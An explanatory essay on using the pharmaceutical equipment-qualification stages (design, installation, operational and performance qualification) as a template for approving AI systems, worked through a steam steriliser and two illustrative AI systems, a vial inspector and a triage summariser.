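# Equipment Qualification (DQ, IQ, OQ, PQ) as a Template for Approving AI in Regulated Settings

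## The four stages of equipment qualification and the gates between them

Equipment qualification means gathering documented evidence that a machine suits its intended use. Drug makers and some other regulated manufacturers do this before they rely on new equipment, usually in four stages. Design qualification (DQ) checks on paper that the proposed design meets the buyer's requirements and the applicable rules. Installation qualification (IQ) confirms that the installed machine matches that design, including its parts, versions and calibration. Operational qualification (OQ) tests whether the machine works as intended across its operating range, including worst cases. Performance qualification (PQ) tests whether it does its job effectively and reproducibly in normal use. Each gate between stages is a written decision by named people on whether the machine may proceed.

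A drug plant or hospital that buys an AI system faces a similar decision. The supplier built the system, the buyer is responsible for what happens, and nobody can check every output afterwards. The four stages are therefore an obvious template. Whether they work for AI depends on what each stage establishes, which is easiest to see on a single machine. The steam steriliser is a good example because a failure of one did much to start equipment qualification.

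### Why manufacturers qualify equipment

A steam steriliser, or autoclave, kills microorganisms with hot steam under pressure. Training slides from DCVMN (2015), a network of vaccine makers in developing countries, describe a design in which steam enters the rear of the chamber behind a baffle plate, flows forward and down through the load, and leaves at the bottom front. The steam heats the load by condensing on it, so it has to push the air out as it flows.

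In 1972 patients at Devonport Hospital in England received dextrose drips that contained live bacteria. Five died, according to the minister, Sir Keith Joseph (Hansard, 1972). Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973), in *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution. The Devonport Incident*, attributed at least four deaths to acute endotoxic shock. Patel and Chotai (2011), in *Documentation and Records*, report that operators had changed how they ran the autoclave and passed the change on only by word of mouth. Maintenance was poor, and staff regularly departed from the written instructions, often to make up for faulty equipment. Only some bottles came out sterile. One MP told the House that the manufacturer had sent out 666 bottles of the sub-batch and that investigators had traced only 155, a third of them contaminated. The committee of inquiry blamed human failings at the firm, and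 added that too many people believed "sterilization of fluids is easily achieved with simple plant" (Hansard, 1972). Patel and Chotai think the modern demand for documented evidence may go back to this case.

A sterility test destroys the unit, so a firm can test only a sample, and a sample is too small to show that the firm meets the standard. *Microbial Landscape of Pharmaceutical Failures*, a 2026 review of American enforcement reports, gives that standard as less than one non-sterile unit in a million. Even if one vial in a thousand were contaminated, which would be a disaster, a firm that tested twenty vials would have only about a 2 percent chance of catching one. The evidence therefore has to come from the process. If a product starts with a thousand spores, the review explains, the sterilisation cycle must cut that number by a factor of a billion to reach one in a million, and a firm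 can establish this only by studying the steriliser.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generalized the argument in its *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987). The guideline told manufacturers that they cannot inspect or test quality into a finished product, and that a supplier's word about its equipment is usually not enough. In its example, a firm made a skin preparation with water from a deionizer, a device that removes dissolved salts. The firm cleaned the device when the built-in indicator signaled. But the indicator measured conductivity, so it did not detect the bacteria growing in the device, and a pathogen ended up in the product. The indicator may have worked perfectly, but nobody had checked whether the deionizer was suitable for the firm's use.

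### From the 1987 guideline to the 2026 recommendations

The FDA's 1987 guideline has no DQ or OQ. It defined installation qualification broadly, as establishing confidence that equipment can operate consistently within its limits, and included worst-case testing. Performance qualification followed, for the process and, for medical devices, the product. The FDA published a revised version, *Process Validation*, in 2011. The agency has long doubted that these qualification terms help with software.

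The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the part of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide on qualification and validation, sets out the full sequence that most drug makers now recognise. The sequence runs from the user requirements specification (URS), the buyer's written list of what the system must do, through DQ, IQ and OQ to PQ. The Commission first issued the annex in 2001 and rewrote it in 2015. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) describes a limited revision now under way, chiefly to make the annex binding on makers of active substances. Publication is due by December 2026, and a comprehensive review is to start afterwards.

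Annex 15 covers all the stages in about a page and a half. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates align their practice, explains them at greater length in *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (PI 006-4, 2026). The document came into force on 1 October 2026 as guidance and training material for inspectors and industry, replacing a 2007 version. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PIC/S updates guideline on process qualification and validation studies* that officials from the British, Irish and American regulators chaired the working group.

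PIC/S excludes the validation of computer systems from PI 006-4 and refers readers to Annex 11, though it notes that the same principles generally apply. Applying the four stages to an AI system therefore extends them beyond the equipment that PI 006-4 covers.

### One steriliser from specification to production

DCVMN's *Performance Qualification Protocol (PQP) for Steam/Air Cycle in the Production Steam Steriliser* (2015) is a model protocol for a real type of machine, a 210-litre autoclave that sterilises small filled vials. It lists a protocol and a report for each of IQ, OQ and PQ. A protocol is the test plan, which the responsible people sign before the work starts; the report gives the results. With the earlier steps added, the paperwork looks like this:

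| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| URS | Needs of production, engineering and quality staff | The URS, under version control |
| DQ | URS, supplier's drawings and specifications, GMP rules | Record that the design meets the URS |
| Factory acceptance test | Approved test protocol, trial material | Approved report, list of faults to fix |
| Site acceptance test | Delivered machine, approved test protocol | Approved report |
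| IQ | Drawings, manuals, IQ protocol | IQ report, calibration records |
| OQ | Installed machine, draft operating procedures, OQ protocol | OQ report, final operating procedures |
| PQ | Production material or a proven substitute, PQ protocol | PQ report |

**URS.** For this steriliser, the buyer would ask for a cycle that holds every vial at 121.1 °C for fifteen minutes, with a load of six to nine trays of 340 vials each (2,040 to 3,060 vials). The buyer would also ask for a port for test probes and a printed record of each cycle. PIC/S suggests marking which requirements are essential and which are flexible, so that the list does not shut out suitable suppliers. Every later test refers back to this document, so a requirement nobody wrote down will probably go untested.

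In **design qualification (DQ)**, staff compare the supplier's drawings, materials, capacity and functions with the user requirements specification (URS), without switching anything on. According to PIC/S, they often also work through the GMP guidance and compare it with the URS. If a probe port is missing, correcting the drawing costs little.

**Acceptance tests.** Before delivery, the buyer may send people to the supplier's factory for a factory acceptance test. They run the machine on trial material, look for faults and missing documents, and start learning to operate it. A site acceptance test after delivery confirms that the supplier made the agreed alterations and that the machine still performs. Under the European Commission's rules, the buyer need not repeat a factory test during IQ or OQ if it can show that transport and installation do not affect the function tested. The buyer might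 not have to recheck the order of the steriliser's programmed phases, but would probably have to repeat a temperature map, because it depends on the plant's own steam supply.

**IQ.** Engineers check each pipe and instrument in the installed machine against the drawings. They also confirm the materials of construction, collect the supplier's manuals, and calibrate the instruments that need it. Much of this is routine. In *All you need to know about equipment validation for sterility testing*, Gebo, Feehely and colleagues (2025) describe an IQ for a laboratory instrument that covers serial numbers, clearance from the wall, room humidity and backup power. They note that vendors often sell standard IQ and OQ scripts that barely vary between customers, whereas each user has to fit the PQ to its own purpose.

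In operational qualification (**OQ**), the steriliser runs, usually with an empty chamber or test materials, according to *Reprocessing of reusable medical devices and other devices in general practice*, guidance from the Australian college of general practitioners (RACGP). Engineers spread temperature probes through the chamber to find its hot and cold spots, and test the alarms and the upper and lower operating limits. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service wants a contractor or independent specialist to do the testing, with the user or its expert as witness, and the worst cases to include recovery from a power cut. PIC/S tells firms to use worst cases to show that the machine can cope with the boundaries of normal variation, but not to push it to the edge of failure. After a successful OQ, the firm can finalise its operating procedures and train its operators.

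**PQ.** The DCVMN protocol shows how much work testing under "normal use" can involve. The team runs thirteen heated cycles: three with the chamber empty, four with probes among the vials, and six with probes sealed inside vials of water. The cycles cover the smallest and largest loads, and each set starts from a cold machine, the hardest case. Ten of the eleven probes must keep working. During the hold, each must read between 121.1 and 124.1 °C and vary by no more than one degree. A daily vacuum test limits leakage to 0.13 kilopascals a minute.

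From the probe readings the team calculates the killing power that the cycle delivered:

F = Δt × Σ 10^((T − 121.1)/10)

T is the temperature at each reading, and Δt is the interval between readings, which is one minute in this protocol. A minute at 121.1 °C adds 1 to F, and a minute at 111.1 °C adds 0.1. Fifteen minutes at the set temperature give F = 15, well above the registered minimum of 8.

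The protocol adds a biological test to the physical measurements. Each probe has a glass ampoule beside it containing at least half a million spores of *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, a very heat-resistant bacterium. After the cycle, the laboratory tries to grow the spores, and no heated ampoule may show growth. Unheated control ampoules must show growth, because otherwise spores that were dead from the start could be mistaken for spores killed by the cycle.

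For each load, the team also runs one weakened cycle of ten minutes. By DCVMN's own figures, this seems a hard test to pass. The protocol allows spores whose numbers take up to two minutes at 121.1 °C to fall by 90 percent. At that rate, ten minutes would reduce half a million spores to about five, which is enough for growth. Even with the least resistant spores allowed, which take one and a half minutes, roughly one ampoule in ten would still hold a survivor. The cycle can pass only if heating and cooling also do a fair amount of the killing. They may, but a careful team would calculate this before signing off on "no growth" as the pass mark.

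After a successful PQ, operators use much less evidence for each production run. They rely on the trace of time, temperature and pressure to confirm sterilisation (DCVMN, 2015). They can do so because the qualification showed that a cycle with that trace kills spores in the coldest part of the chamber.

PIC/S scales qualification work to a machine's complexity and criticality, and notes that an autoclave would likely need more of it than a machine that puts leaflets into boxes.

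### How a gate works

The acceptance criteria for a gate need to be set before the results are known. A team that sees 120.8 °C on the printout before deciding what temperature is acceptable will be tempted to accept 120.8 °C. In the DCVMN protocol, a microbiologist, the operations manager and the quality assurance manager sign the tests and their acceptance criteria before anyone runs a cycle. Each test sheet ends with "Pass/Fail" and has room for the same three people to sign below the analyst. They also review the final report.

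Protocols sometimes contain mistakes. This one gives the forced cooling phase of the normal cycle as thirty minutes in its description but fifteen in the acceptance criteria for the empty chamber. A team that approved it without correcting this would fail its own criterion on the first run. The team could still change the number, but the European Commission's rules treat a significant change to an approved protocol during the work as a deviation, which the team must document and justify scientifically.

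A result that fails its acceptance criterion is also a deviation. Suppose spores grow in one ampoule after the weakened cycle. The team must record this, investigate it fully, and discuss in the report what it means for the qualification. They might find a cold spot that the earlier mapping had missed, or a batch of unusually resistant spores. Rerunning the cycle until the ampoules stay clear and filing only the last result would defeat the purpose of the test. In 1987 the FDA was stricter about the outcome. Equipment had to meet all the acceptance criteria, and after a failure the firm had to find the cause, correct it and run more tests.

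Once the results are in, the responsible people formally release the machine to the next stage, either in the report or in a separate document. The European Commission permits conditional approval while certain criteria or deviations remain open, provided a documented assessment finds no significant impact on the next activity. For example, the steriliser's OQ can start without a spare-parts list, but it should wait if a temperature sensor is uncalibrated, because every reading in the OQ would depend on that sensor.

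How strict a gate is depends largely on how "significant" is interpreted, and the people who interpret it work for the company that wants the machine running. PIC/S expects all relevant staff and the quality unit to approve the protocols and criteria, but no regulator countersigns each gate. The gate adds a dated record of who accepted which open problem and why. An inspector can challenge that record later, which constrains the company, though less than an outside veto would.

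The stages are also not always separate in practice. The European Commission lets firms combine IQ with OQ where the equipment allows it, and carry out PQ together with OQ or with process validation. PIC/S also accepts approaches that use other names, such as the engineering standard ASTM E2500, if they show that the equipment is fit for purpose. This flexibility has had critics. *Position Paper* (2009), by an industry author in Pharmaceutical Technology, argued that there was a directed effort to do away with IQ and OQ altogether. Merging two stages reduces paperwork, but it also removes a point at which someone had to stop and sign.

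### Equipment, process and later changes

Firms qualify equipment and validate processes. PIC/S separates the two by what the tester compares the results with, which is the machine's URS in PQ and the master batch record (the approved instructions for making a particular product) in process validation. In the DCVMN protocol, for example, PQ uses vials of water, and a separate validation study has to show that the actual injection behaves the same way. PIC/S concedes that the border is not always clear. A well-designed PQ may serve for both if a firm buys a machine for one product with a defined process, but this is unlikely if the firm buys the machine before knowing what it will make.

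In Annex 15, the European Commission generally accepts three consecutive batches as the minimum for validating a process the traditional way, but allows other numbers if they are justified. Eglovitch reports that the new PIC/S text drops the fixed number and has manufacturers set their own, based on their understanding of the process and the risk of variation.

In change control, qualified people from the relevant disciplines formally review any change that might affect a system's qualified status. Requalification means repeating some or all of the checks, either after such a change or at set intervals in case small changes have added up. The FDA gave the example of a tablet maker that swaps one type of blender for another, assumes that the two mix alike, and produces tablets of differing strength. The remedy is a new IQ for the blender and a new PQ for the process that uses it.

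### Two illustrative AI systems

Two AI systems, both invented for the purpose of illustration, make it possible to try the stages on something other than a steriliser.

The *vial inspector* works at the end of a filling line in a drug plant. Cameras photograph each sealed vial, and an image model scores each picture for defects such as cracks, particles or a badly seated stopper. If the score exceeds the plant's threshold, the line ejects the vial. The supplier trained the model on labelled pictures and then froze its parameters, so it is a static model that does not learn during use. Its output is deterministic, meaning that identical images always receive identical scores. The plant works under GMP, and its quality unit already qualifies the conveyor and the cameras. AI-specific rules for such plants are coming, but Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of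 Human Oversight Of AI* still described the relevant EU annex as a draft in November 2026.

The *triage summariser* works in a hospital emergency department. When a patient arrives, the hospital's software sends the patient's record and a prompt, the written instructions for the summary, to a large language model that a supplier runs on its own servers. The model returns half a page of text, which a nurse reads before deciding how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The hospital writes the prompt and chooses which documents to send. The supplier controls the model and can replace it. If the nurse requests a summary of the same record twice, the wording may differ, and occasionally the facts included may differ too. GMP does not govern triage, so the hospital would be adopting the four stages by choice, and its staff may never have worked with them. Gebo and colleagues observe that even in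 clinical laboratories, people often overlook IQ and OQ or leave them undocumented.

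## Design qualification: fixing the intended use and the pass marks

Design qualification (DQ) works for the steriliser because a drawing shows what the machine will be like. The vial inspector has no such drawing. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that the supplier fixed by training, and nobody can read them and tell whether the model will detect a hairline crack. Staff can still check on paper the model's task, the pictures it will receive, the performance it must reach, and the failures the supplier already knows about.

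PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* contains the most detailed rules for doing this in a drug plant. PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on it in July 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (2026) expects to publish the final version in early 2027. The draft covers systems like the vial inspector but bars large language models from critical GMP uses.

### Intended use and the range of inputs

Under clause 3.1, the user describes in detail the model's intended use and the tasks it will assist or automate. The description must cover the data the model will receive, including "all common and rare variations", and identify limitations and possible erroneous or biased inputs. A process expert (in the plant, someone who knows vial inspection) is responsible for the description, and the firm must approve it before acceptance testing starts.

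A usable description might be "scores pictures of sealed clear-glass vials of one named injection, on one line, at up to 300 vials a minute, for cracks, visible particles and badly seated stoppers." "Finds defective vials" would not be enough. The expert would then list what can vary, such as slight differences between vials from two glass suppliers, lamps dimming with age, and bubbles forming after filling.

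Rare variations are harder to list, and the training pictures probably contain few of them. Staff interviewed for *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set for Personnel* (2025), a study of drug production in hospitals, said that fibres were the most common particles they saw. Glass was less common, and rubber from the stoppers was the rarest of the three. They also described particles partly by how they move after someone gently swirls the vial. Rubber sinks fast, while fibres drift. A single still photograph doesn't record movement, so if the supplier's design takes only one picture of each vial, the expert can object at this stage, before anyone buys a camera.

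Under clause 3.2, the user divides the inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by site, equipment, product, or type and severity of defect. In Pharmaceutical Online, a compliance adviser described a European drug maker that built an AI tool to read deviation reports and propose a risk class for each. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the firm also used it at a packaging site, where reports lacked words such as "sterile". It rated every deviation at the packaging site medium or low, including some that should have been high. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable, and the adviser's team found the error only when it compared a few months of results by site. If the firm had listed its sites as subgroups and compared the list with the training data, it could have found the gap without running the tool.

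### Choosing what to measure

Clause 4.1 requires metrics that suit the intended use. Its examples for a model that accepts or rejects products include sensitivity (the share of defective vials the model rejects), specificity (the share of good vials it accepts) and accuracy (the share of all vials it classifies correctly). Accuracy would be a poor choice here. If 50 vials in a run of 10,000 are defective, a model that accepts every vial is 99.5 percent accurate but misses all 50 defective ones.

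The plant needs a pass mark for good vials as well as for defective ones, because it can reach any sensitivity by lowering the threshold and throwing away more product. Even with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, the line would eject about 100 good vials from that run along with 45 defective ones. The article *Automated Visual Inspection* gives air bubbles as one cause of false rejects. Some companies have staff reinspect the ejected vials, but the article warns that they may pass vials that really are defective, and that the FDA could regard the practice as "testing-into-compliance", which means repeating a test until the product passes. The plant should therefore decide what will happen to ejected vials before it decides how many false rejects it can tolerate.

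Under clause 4.2, the process expert defines the acceptance criteria, and the firm approves them before testing. The criteria may differ between subgroups. Inspectors of injectable drugs already vary their criteria by type of defect. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* (2025) describes critical, major and minor defects, each with its own limit. A crack that could let bacteria in deserves a stricter limit than a scratch on the glass.

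### The "no decrease" rule

Clause 4.3 requires these pass marks to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the user has to know how well that process performs. The clause cites section 2.7 of the companion draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11* on computerised systems, but in the consultation version that section is about security threats. The broader rule behind clause 4.3 is in section 2.8, under which replacing a manual operation must not reduce product quality, patient safety or data integrity, or increase the overall risk of the process.

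The idea is already familiar to makers of injections. PDA Letter, an industry magazine, quotes the revised EU rules for sterile products, which require automated inspection to be "equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods".

A plant cannot get the human detection rate from its production records. They count the defective vials that inspectors caught, and nobody counted the ones they missed. The plant has to prepare vials with known defects, mix them with good ones, and have its inspectors examine them without knowing which are which. Suppose it does this with 1,000 defective vials and later shows the same vials to the model. All the figures here are invented:

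| Defect | Vials | Inspectors find | Model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibres | 700 | 560 (80%) | 630 (90%) |
| Badly seated stoppers | 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Cracks | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| All defects | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 870 (87%) |

If the plant had set a single pass mark of 83 percent, the model would pass with 87 percent, although it misses 40 cracked vials where the inspectors missed 10. The overall figure also depends on the mix of defects. With equal numbers of each, the inspectors would score 87 percent and the model 80. The process expert should therefore set separate pass marks of at least 80, 90 and 90 percent, and the model would fail on cracks. Clause 4.3 does not say whether the comparison applies to each subgroup, so a plant could argue that the model's original overall score is enough. That argument would be hard to defend under section 2.8 of the Annex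 11 draft, because more cracked vials would reach patients.

The baseline also depends on how the plant measures it. According to *Effects of the Annex 1 draft on 100% inspection of Parenterals*, an earlier draft of the sterile-products rules called for qualifying inspectors under worst-case conditions, such as a fast line or fatigue at the end of a shift. That is a sensible way to test inspectors, but a baseline taken only from tired people would be too easy for the model to beat. Measuring inspectors over a whole ordinary shift would give a fairer baseline.

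A plant could avoid measuring its inspectors' actual detection rate by holding the machine to the fixed standard that inspectors must meet to qualify. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* describes using similar criteria for machines and inspectors as reasonable and consistent. But if inspectors must find 70 percent of defective vials to qualify and actually find 83 percent, a machine that finds 75 percent would pass, and the plant would ship more defective vials than before.

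Assuming that a machine will outperform people is also risky. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, three technicians found every visible particle by manual inspection, whereas automated image analysis found 28 percent. The study used only 41 vials, and the added particles included fairly large pieces of glass, so we can't conclude much from it about industrial machines. Still, a pharmacy that skipped the comparison might have bought a machine that performed much worse than its own technicians.

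AI researchers have had trouble with human baselines too. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found human baselines with small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no stated uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A plant could use almost the same list for its inspectors.

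The right comparison is less obvious for the triage summariser. At present, nurses read the record themselves in whatever time they have. The baseline is how often they miss something that should have changed the patient's priority, and few hospitals are likely to know this. Since the nurse still makes the decision, the hospital would need to compare nurses who have the summary with nurses who do not. Counting errors in the summaries would not be enough to show whether patients are better or worse off.

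### What the supplier has to hand over

The plant needs information from the supplier to complete this check. To compare its inputs with the training data, it needs to know which products, cameras and lighting the supplier used for its pictures, how many pictures showed each defect, and who labelled them. It also needs test results for each subgroup, evidence that the supplier did not test the model on pictures it had trained on, and a list of known failures, such as those caused by glare from metal caps. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) names some standard forms for this information, including data cards, model cards and evaluation reports.

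Clause 2.2 of the Annex 22 draft requires the user to have and review the documentation even if the supplier did all the training and testing. The Annex 11 draft adds that a user who relies on a supplier's qualification work should audit or thoroughly assess the supplier, according to risk, and be able to produce and explain the documents at its own site. The contract should list what the supplier will provide, and the user can obtain all this much more easily before paying.

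Public summaries of medical AI devices often leave out evidence of fairness and of validation across several sites, devices or datasets. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 summaries of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025, and excluded 586 that had no relevant evidence on trustworthiness. Of the remaining 519, a quarter (about 12 percent of all 1,105) reported subgroup results or other evidence of fairness, and a third (about 16 percent of all 1,105) reported validation across several sites, devices or datasets. Subgroup reporting rose from 13 percent of the included summaries in 2021 to 34 percent in 2025, but reporting as a whole did not improve. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5 percent of 1,357 cleared AI devices to registered prospective clinical trials, HealthDay reported in August 2026.

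A manufacturer may have evidence that its public summary leaves out. A drug maker or hospital that buys a specialised device can ask for the full test report and refuse to sign without it.

Buyers of general-purpose models probably have less leverage, because the developer sells the same service to everyone. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure items. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may reflect new items and newly added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also dropped. Training data was among the most opaque subjects, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether a high test score reflects skill or memorized answers. Transparency scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney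 to 95 for IBM, and companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more. A hospital that requires documentation when choosing a model may therefore get a fair amount of it.

Many hospitals do not make up for the gaps with their own checks. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites one survey in which 47 percent of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI, and another in which 71 percent of the hospitals that had adopted AI did.

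### Can a general-purpose model pass?

One view is that design qualification cannot be done for a general-purpose model used in triage, because the developer did not design it for that use. The hospital does not know whether the training data contained emergency records like its own. The published scores are for other tasks, and the developer cannot list the model's failures in a use it has never studied. The hospital therefore has hardly any supplier information to compare its requirements with.

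Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose applying the check to the whole application when AI agents are used in clinical trials. Their check starts with a statement that fixes the users, the workflow, the permitted data sources, the connected systems, the decisions that the output influences, prohibited actions, points at which the system must hand over to a person, and assumptions about human oversight. Documents about the model would not be enough, as one of their examples shows. A system that ranks hospitals as trial sites could read the protocol correctly and retrieve the right enrolment history, but still produce a misleading ranking because one component failed to pass on the sites' current capacity. The authors accept that someone still has to test whether different assessors would reach the same result. Most of them work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA,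 companies with an interest in seeing such systems approved.

The Annex 11 draft partly supports the wider check. It has users write requirements for every system, including off-the-shelf products and online services. A commercial database was not designed for one particular drug plant either, but its supplier can specify what each function does.

A paper check of the triage summariser's application would find faults. The hospital's software might send only the latest twenty pages of a long record and omit an old allergy. The nurse's screen might have no link back to the record, or the summary might arrive after most nurses have already decided. Staff can spot all of these in a design document and fix them cheaply.

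Checking the application is the better approach, since the nurse and the patient depend on all of it. But it does not fully answer the objection, because no document available to the hospital will show whether the model tends to leave blood thinners out of its summaries. With a steriliser, the hospital can use DQ to rule out an unsuitable machine before purchase. DQ for the summariser can rule out a badly designed application, but the model's suitability must be judged mostly by later tests, so the pass marks for those tests matter more. Burugupalli and colleagues rate the risk of a use before they count human review as a safeguard. Following that order, the hospital would first consider what happens if a nurse trusts a summary that omits a blood thinner, then use that to set its limit on omissions.

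## Installation qualification: recording exactly which system is in place

When a steriliser arrives, engineers can compare its pipes and serial numbers with the drawings. Most parts of an AI system are files and settings, so two installations can look identical on screen and still run different versions. In installation qualification (IQ), the buyer therefore has to record exactly which parts make up the system, and then show that it gives the same results on site as at the supplier.

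*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes IQ for a system similar to the vial inspector. This one uses deep learning to inspect Class III medical devices, the highest-risk group, which includes pacemakers and heart valves. The IQ list, taken from GAMP 5, an industry guide to computerised systems, covers camera models, GPU types (the chips that do the model's calculations), driver and firmware versions, the pixel-to-millimetre calibration, and the version of the script that built the software.

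The calibration matters whenever the system measures defects as well as detecting them. Suppose each pixel represents 0.05 mm, so a crack 20 pixels long measures 1 mm. If a technician mounts the camera 10 percent further away, the same crack covers about 18 pixels and the software reports 0.9 mm, so a vial that should fail a 1 mm limit passes.

The list gives only examples, and none identifies the trained model itself. The script version shows which code the engineers ran, but the same code can produce different parameters in two training runs. The plant should therefore also record a hash of the model file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so staff can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file the supplier tested.

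### An inventory for an AI system

A fuller inventory, covering both the vial inspector and the triage summariser, might look like this:

| Component | What to record | How a difference can alter results |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, fingerprint of the file | A retrained model may score the same picture differently |
| Inference software, which runs the model | Version, settings for handling several requests at once | Grouping requests differently changes the rounding |
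| Numerical precision | Number format, such as 16-bit or 8-bit | Coarser numbers can push a borderline score across the threshold |
| Hardware and drivers | GPU model, driver version | Different chips add numbers in a different order |
| Camera or scanner | Model, firmware, lens, lighting, calibration | Defects look sharper, darker or larger |
| Input preprocessing | File format, cropping, units, rule for missing values | The model receives data unlike its training data |
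| Decision settings | Threshold for each line or device | The same score leads to a different decision |
| System prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request | Full text, fingerprint | Different wording changes what a summary includes |
| Document store | List of files, date of the search index | The model may receive an outdated protocol |
| Connected tools | Version and permissions of each | A failed lookup may leave out a test result |
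| Access rights | Who can change each item above | Someone may alter a setting without review |
| Logs | What the system stores, and for how long | Results stay the same, but staff cannot trace a fault |

Zanon Diaz and colleagues link the last two rows to US rules on electronic records, which require role-based permissions and an audit trail showing who changed which parameter and when. Without these controls, the inventory is accurate only on the day someone writes it, because users can later change many of the items.

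Recording the version number also takes more care for an AI system than for a pump. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that suppliers regularly update the AI models that regulators have cleared for reading mammograms. A product name alone therefore does not identify what a hospital has installed.

Some of the other items can change a system's output even though they look minor. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested several of them on a system that reads public FDA documents and judges whether a device meets a requirement. The system labelled each of 776 device-requirement pairs, for example as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied". When Suzuki ran it on a different model of GPU, with the same software and settings, 34 of the labels changed. Tiny differences in rounding can make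 a language model choose a different word, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. A second machine with the new GPU model gave exactly the same results as the first machine with it, which suggests that the installer needs to record the GPU model more than the individual unit.

One setting of the inference software limits how much text it reads in a single step. Lowering the limit had no effect when the system handled one item at a time, but when it handled eight at once, the lower limit changed six labels in one run and eight in another. An installer who tested only one item at a time would have concluded that the setting was harmless.

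Suzuki did not measure which labels were correct, so the changes aren't necessarily errors. Suzuki also works for the company that sells the system. A hospital that swaps a GPU during a repair would still need to know that about 4 percent of its results might change.

### Cameras and scanners

Mammography shows how much imaging equipment can vary. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected settings from 498 machines in the UK. The machines covered seven models, and each model had between two and seven software versions in use. Seven Fujifilm machines used five image-processing settings. Many Siemens machines used a higher X-ray dose than standard, some 50 percent higher, which makes images less grainy.

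A radiologist may barely notice such differences. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system began recalling about four times as many women after an upgrade to the imaging software changed the sharpness of the images, though people could hardly see the change. Recalls returned to normal after someone reset the AI's threshold.

A new scanner can have a similar effect. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model on past NHS images. The model recalled 10.9 percent of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3 percent of those scanned on an older machine from the same manufacturer. The team then ran the model on live cases at 12 sites without using its output, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3 and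 12.3 percent of women at the two screening services, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. The team reset the thresholds. They thought newer scanners had contributed to the problem, along with changes in the patients and in how human readers worked.

A site with several types of scanner may need several thresholds. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports that one commercial model's performance varied considerably between images from three mammography machines in Switzerland. The study tested the model both with one general threshold and with a separate threshold for each machine.

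Installers can read many of these settings from the header of each image file. Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers store them in different places, often as codes without a key. They also warn that some entries are missing or wrong. For a new installation, checking the header against the machine itself would be safer.

### Sound models with faulty inputs

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an integration fault at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The team had built a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. In development, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team then ran the model silently, which means it processed live cases but clinicians did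 not see its output. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, and it flagged all 523 kidneys.

The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting the model for age and side raised AUROC only to 0.51. The team then found that the original pictures were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team saved the new pictures as JPEGs, the original image-only model reached an AUROC of 0.84.

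Even with the format corrected, the model classified only 26 percent of the healthy kidneys as healthy, compared with 69 percent in development, so the threshold probably no longer suited the new patients. The team retrained the model on the old and new pictures together. Because they had now used the silent-run data for repairs and training, they needed another 711 kidneys for an independent test.

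Comparing file formats beforehand might have taken an afternoon. Instead, the team spent part of a silent run of several months finding a formatting error, after first suspecting that the patients explained the poor result. This is a good reason to finish IQ before testing performance. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024) recommend the same order in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, with a check that the tool works with local systems before any test of how well it performs.

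The silent run exposed the fault before any patient was affected. *From compute to care* reports that silent testing of a hospital early-warning system also exposed faults in models and data pipelines, which led to numerous updates before launch. But silent runs reliably expose only large faults. If AUROC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.86, the team might have attributed the drop to the younger patients and stopped looking.

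Smaller losses of this kind are common. *DEPLOYR* describes twelve models that ran silently on live hospital records. Their AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on past data. The authors suggest three possible causes: changes in the data over time, fields that were not yet available when the model ran, and imperfect matching of fields between the two databases. They could not say how much each contributed.

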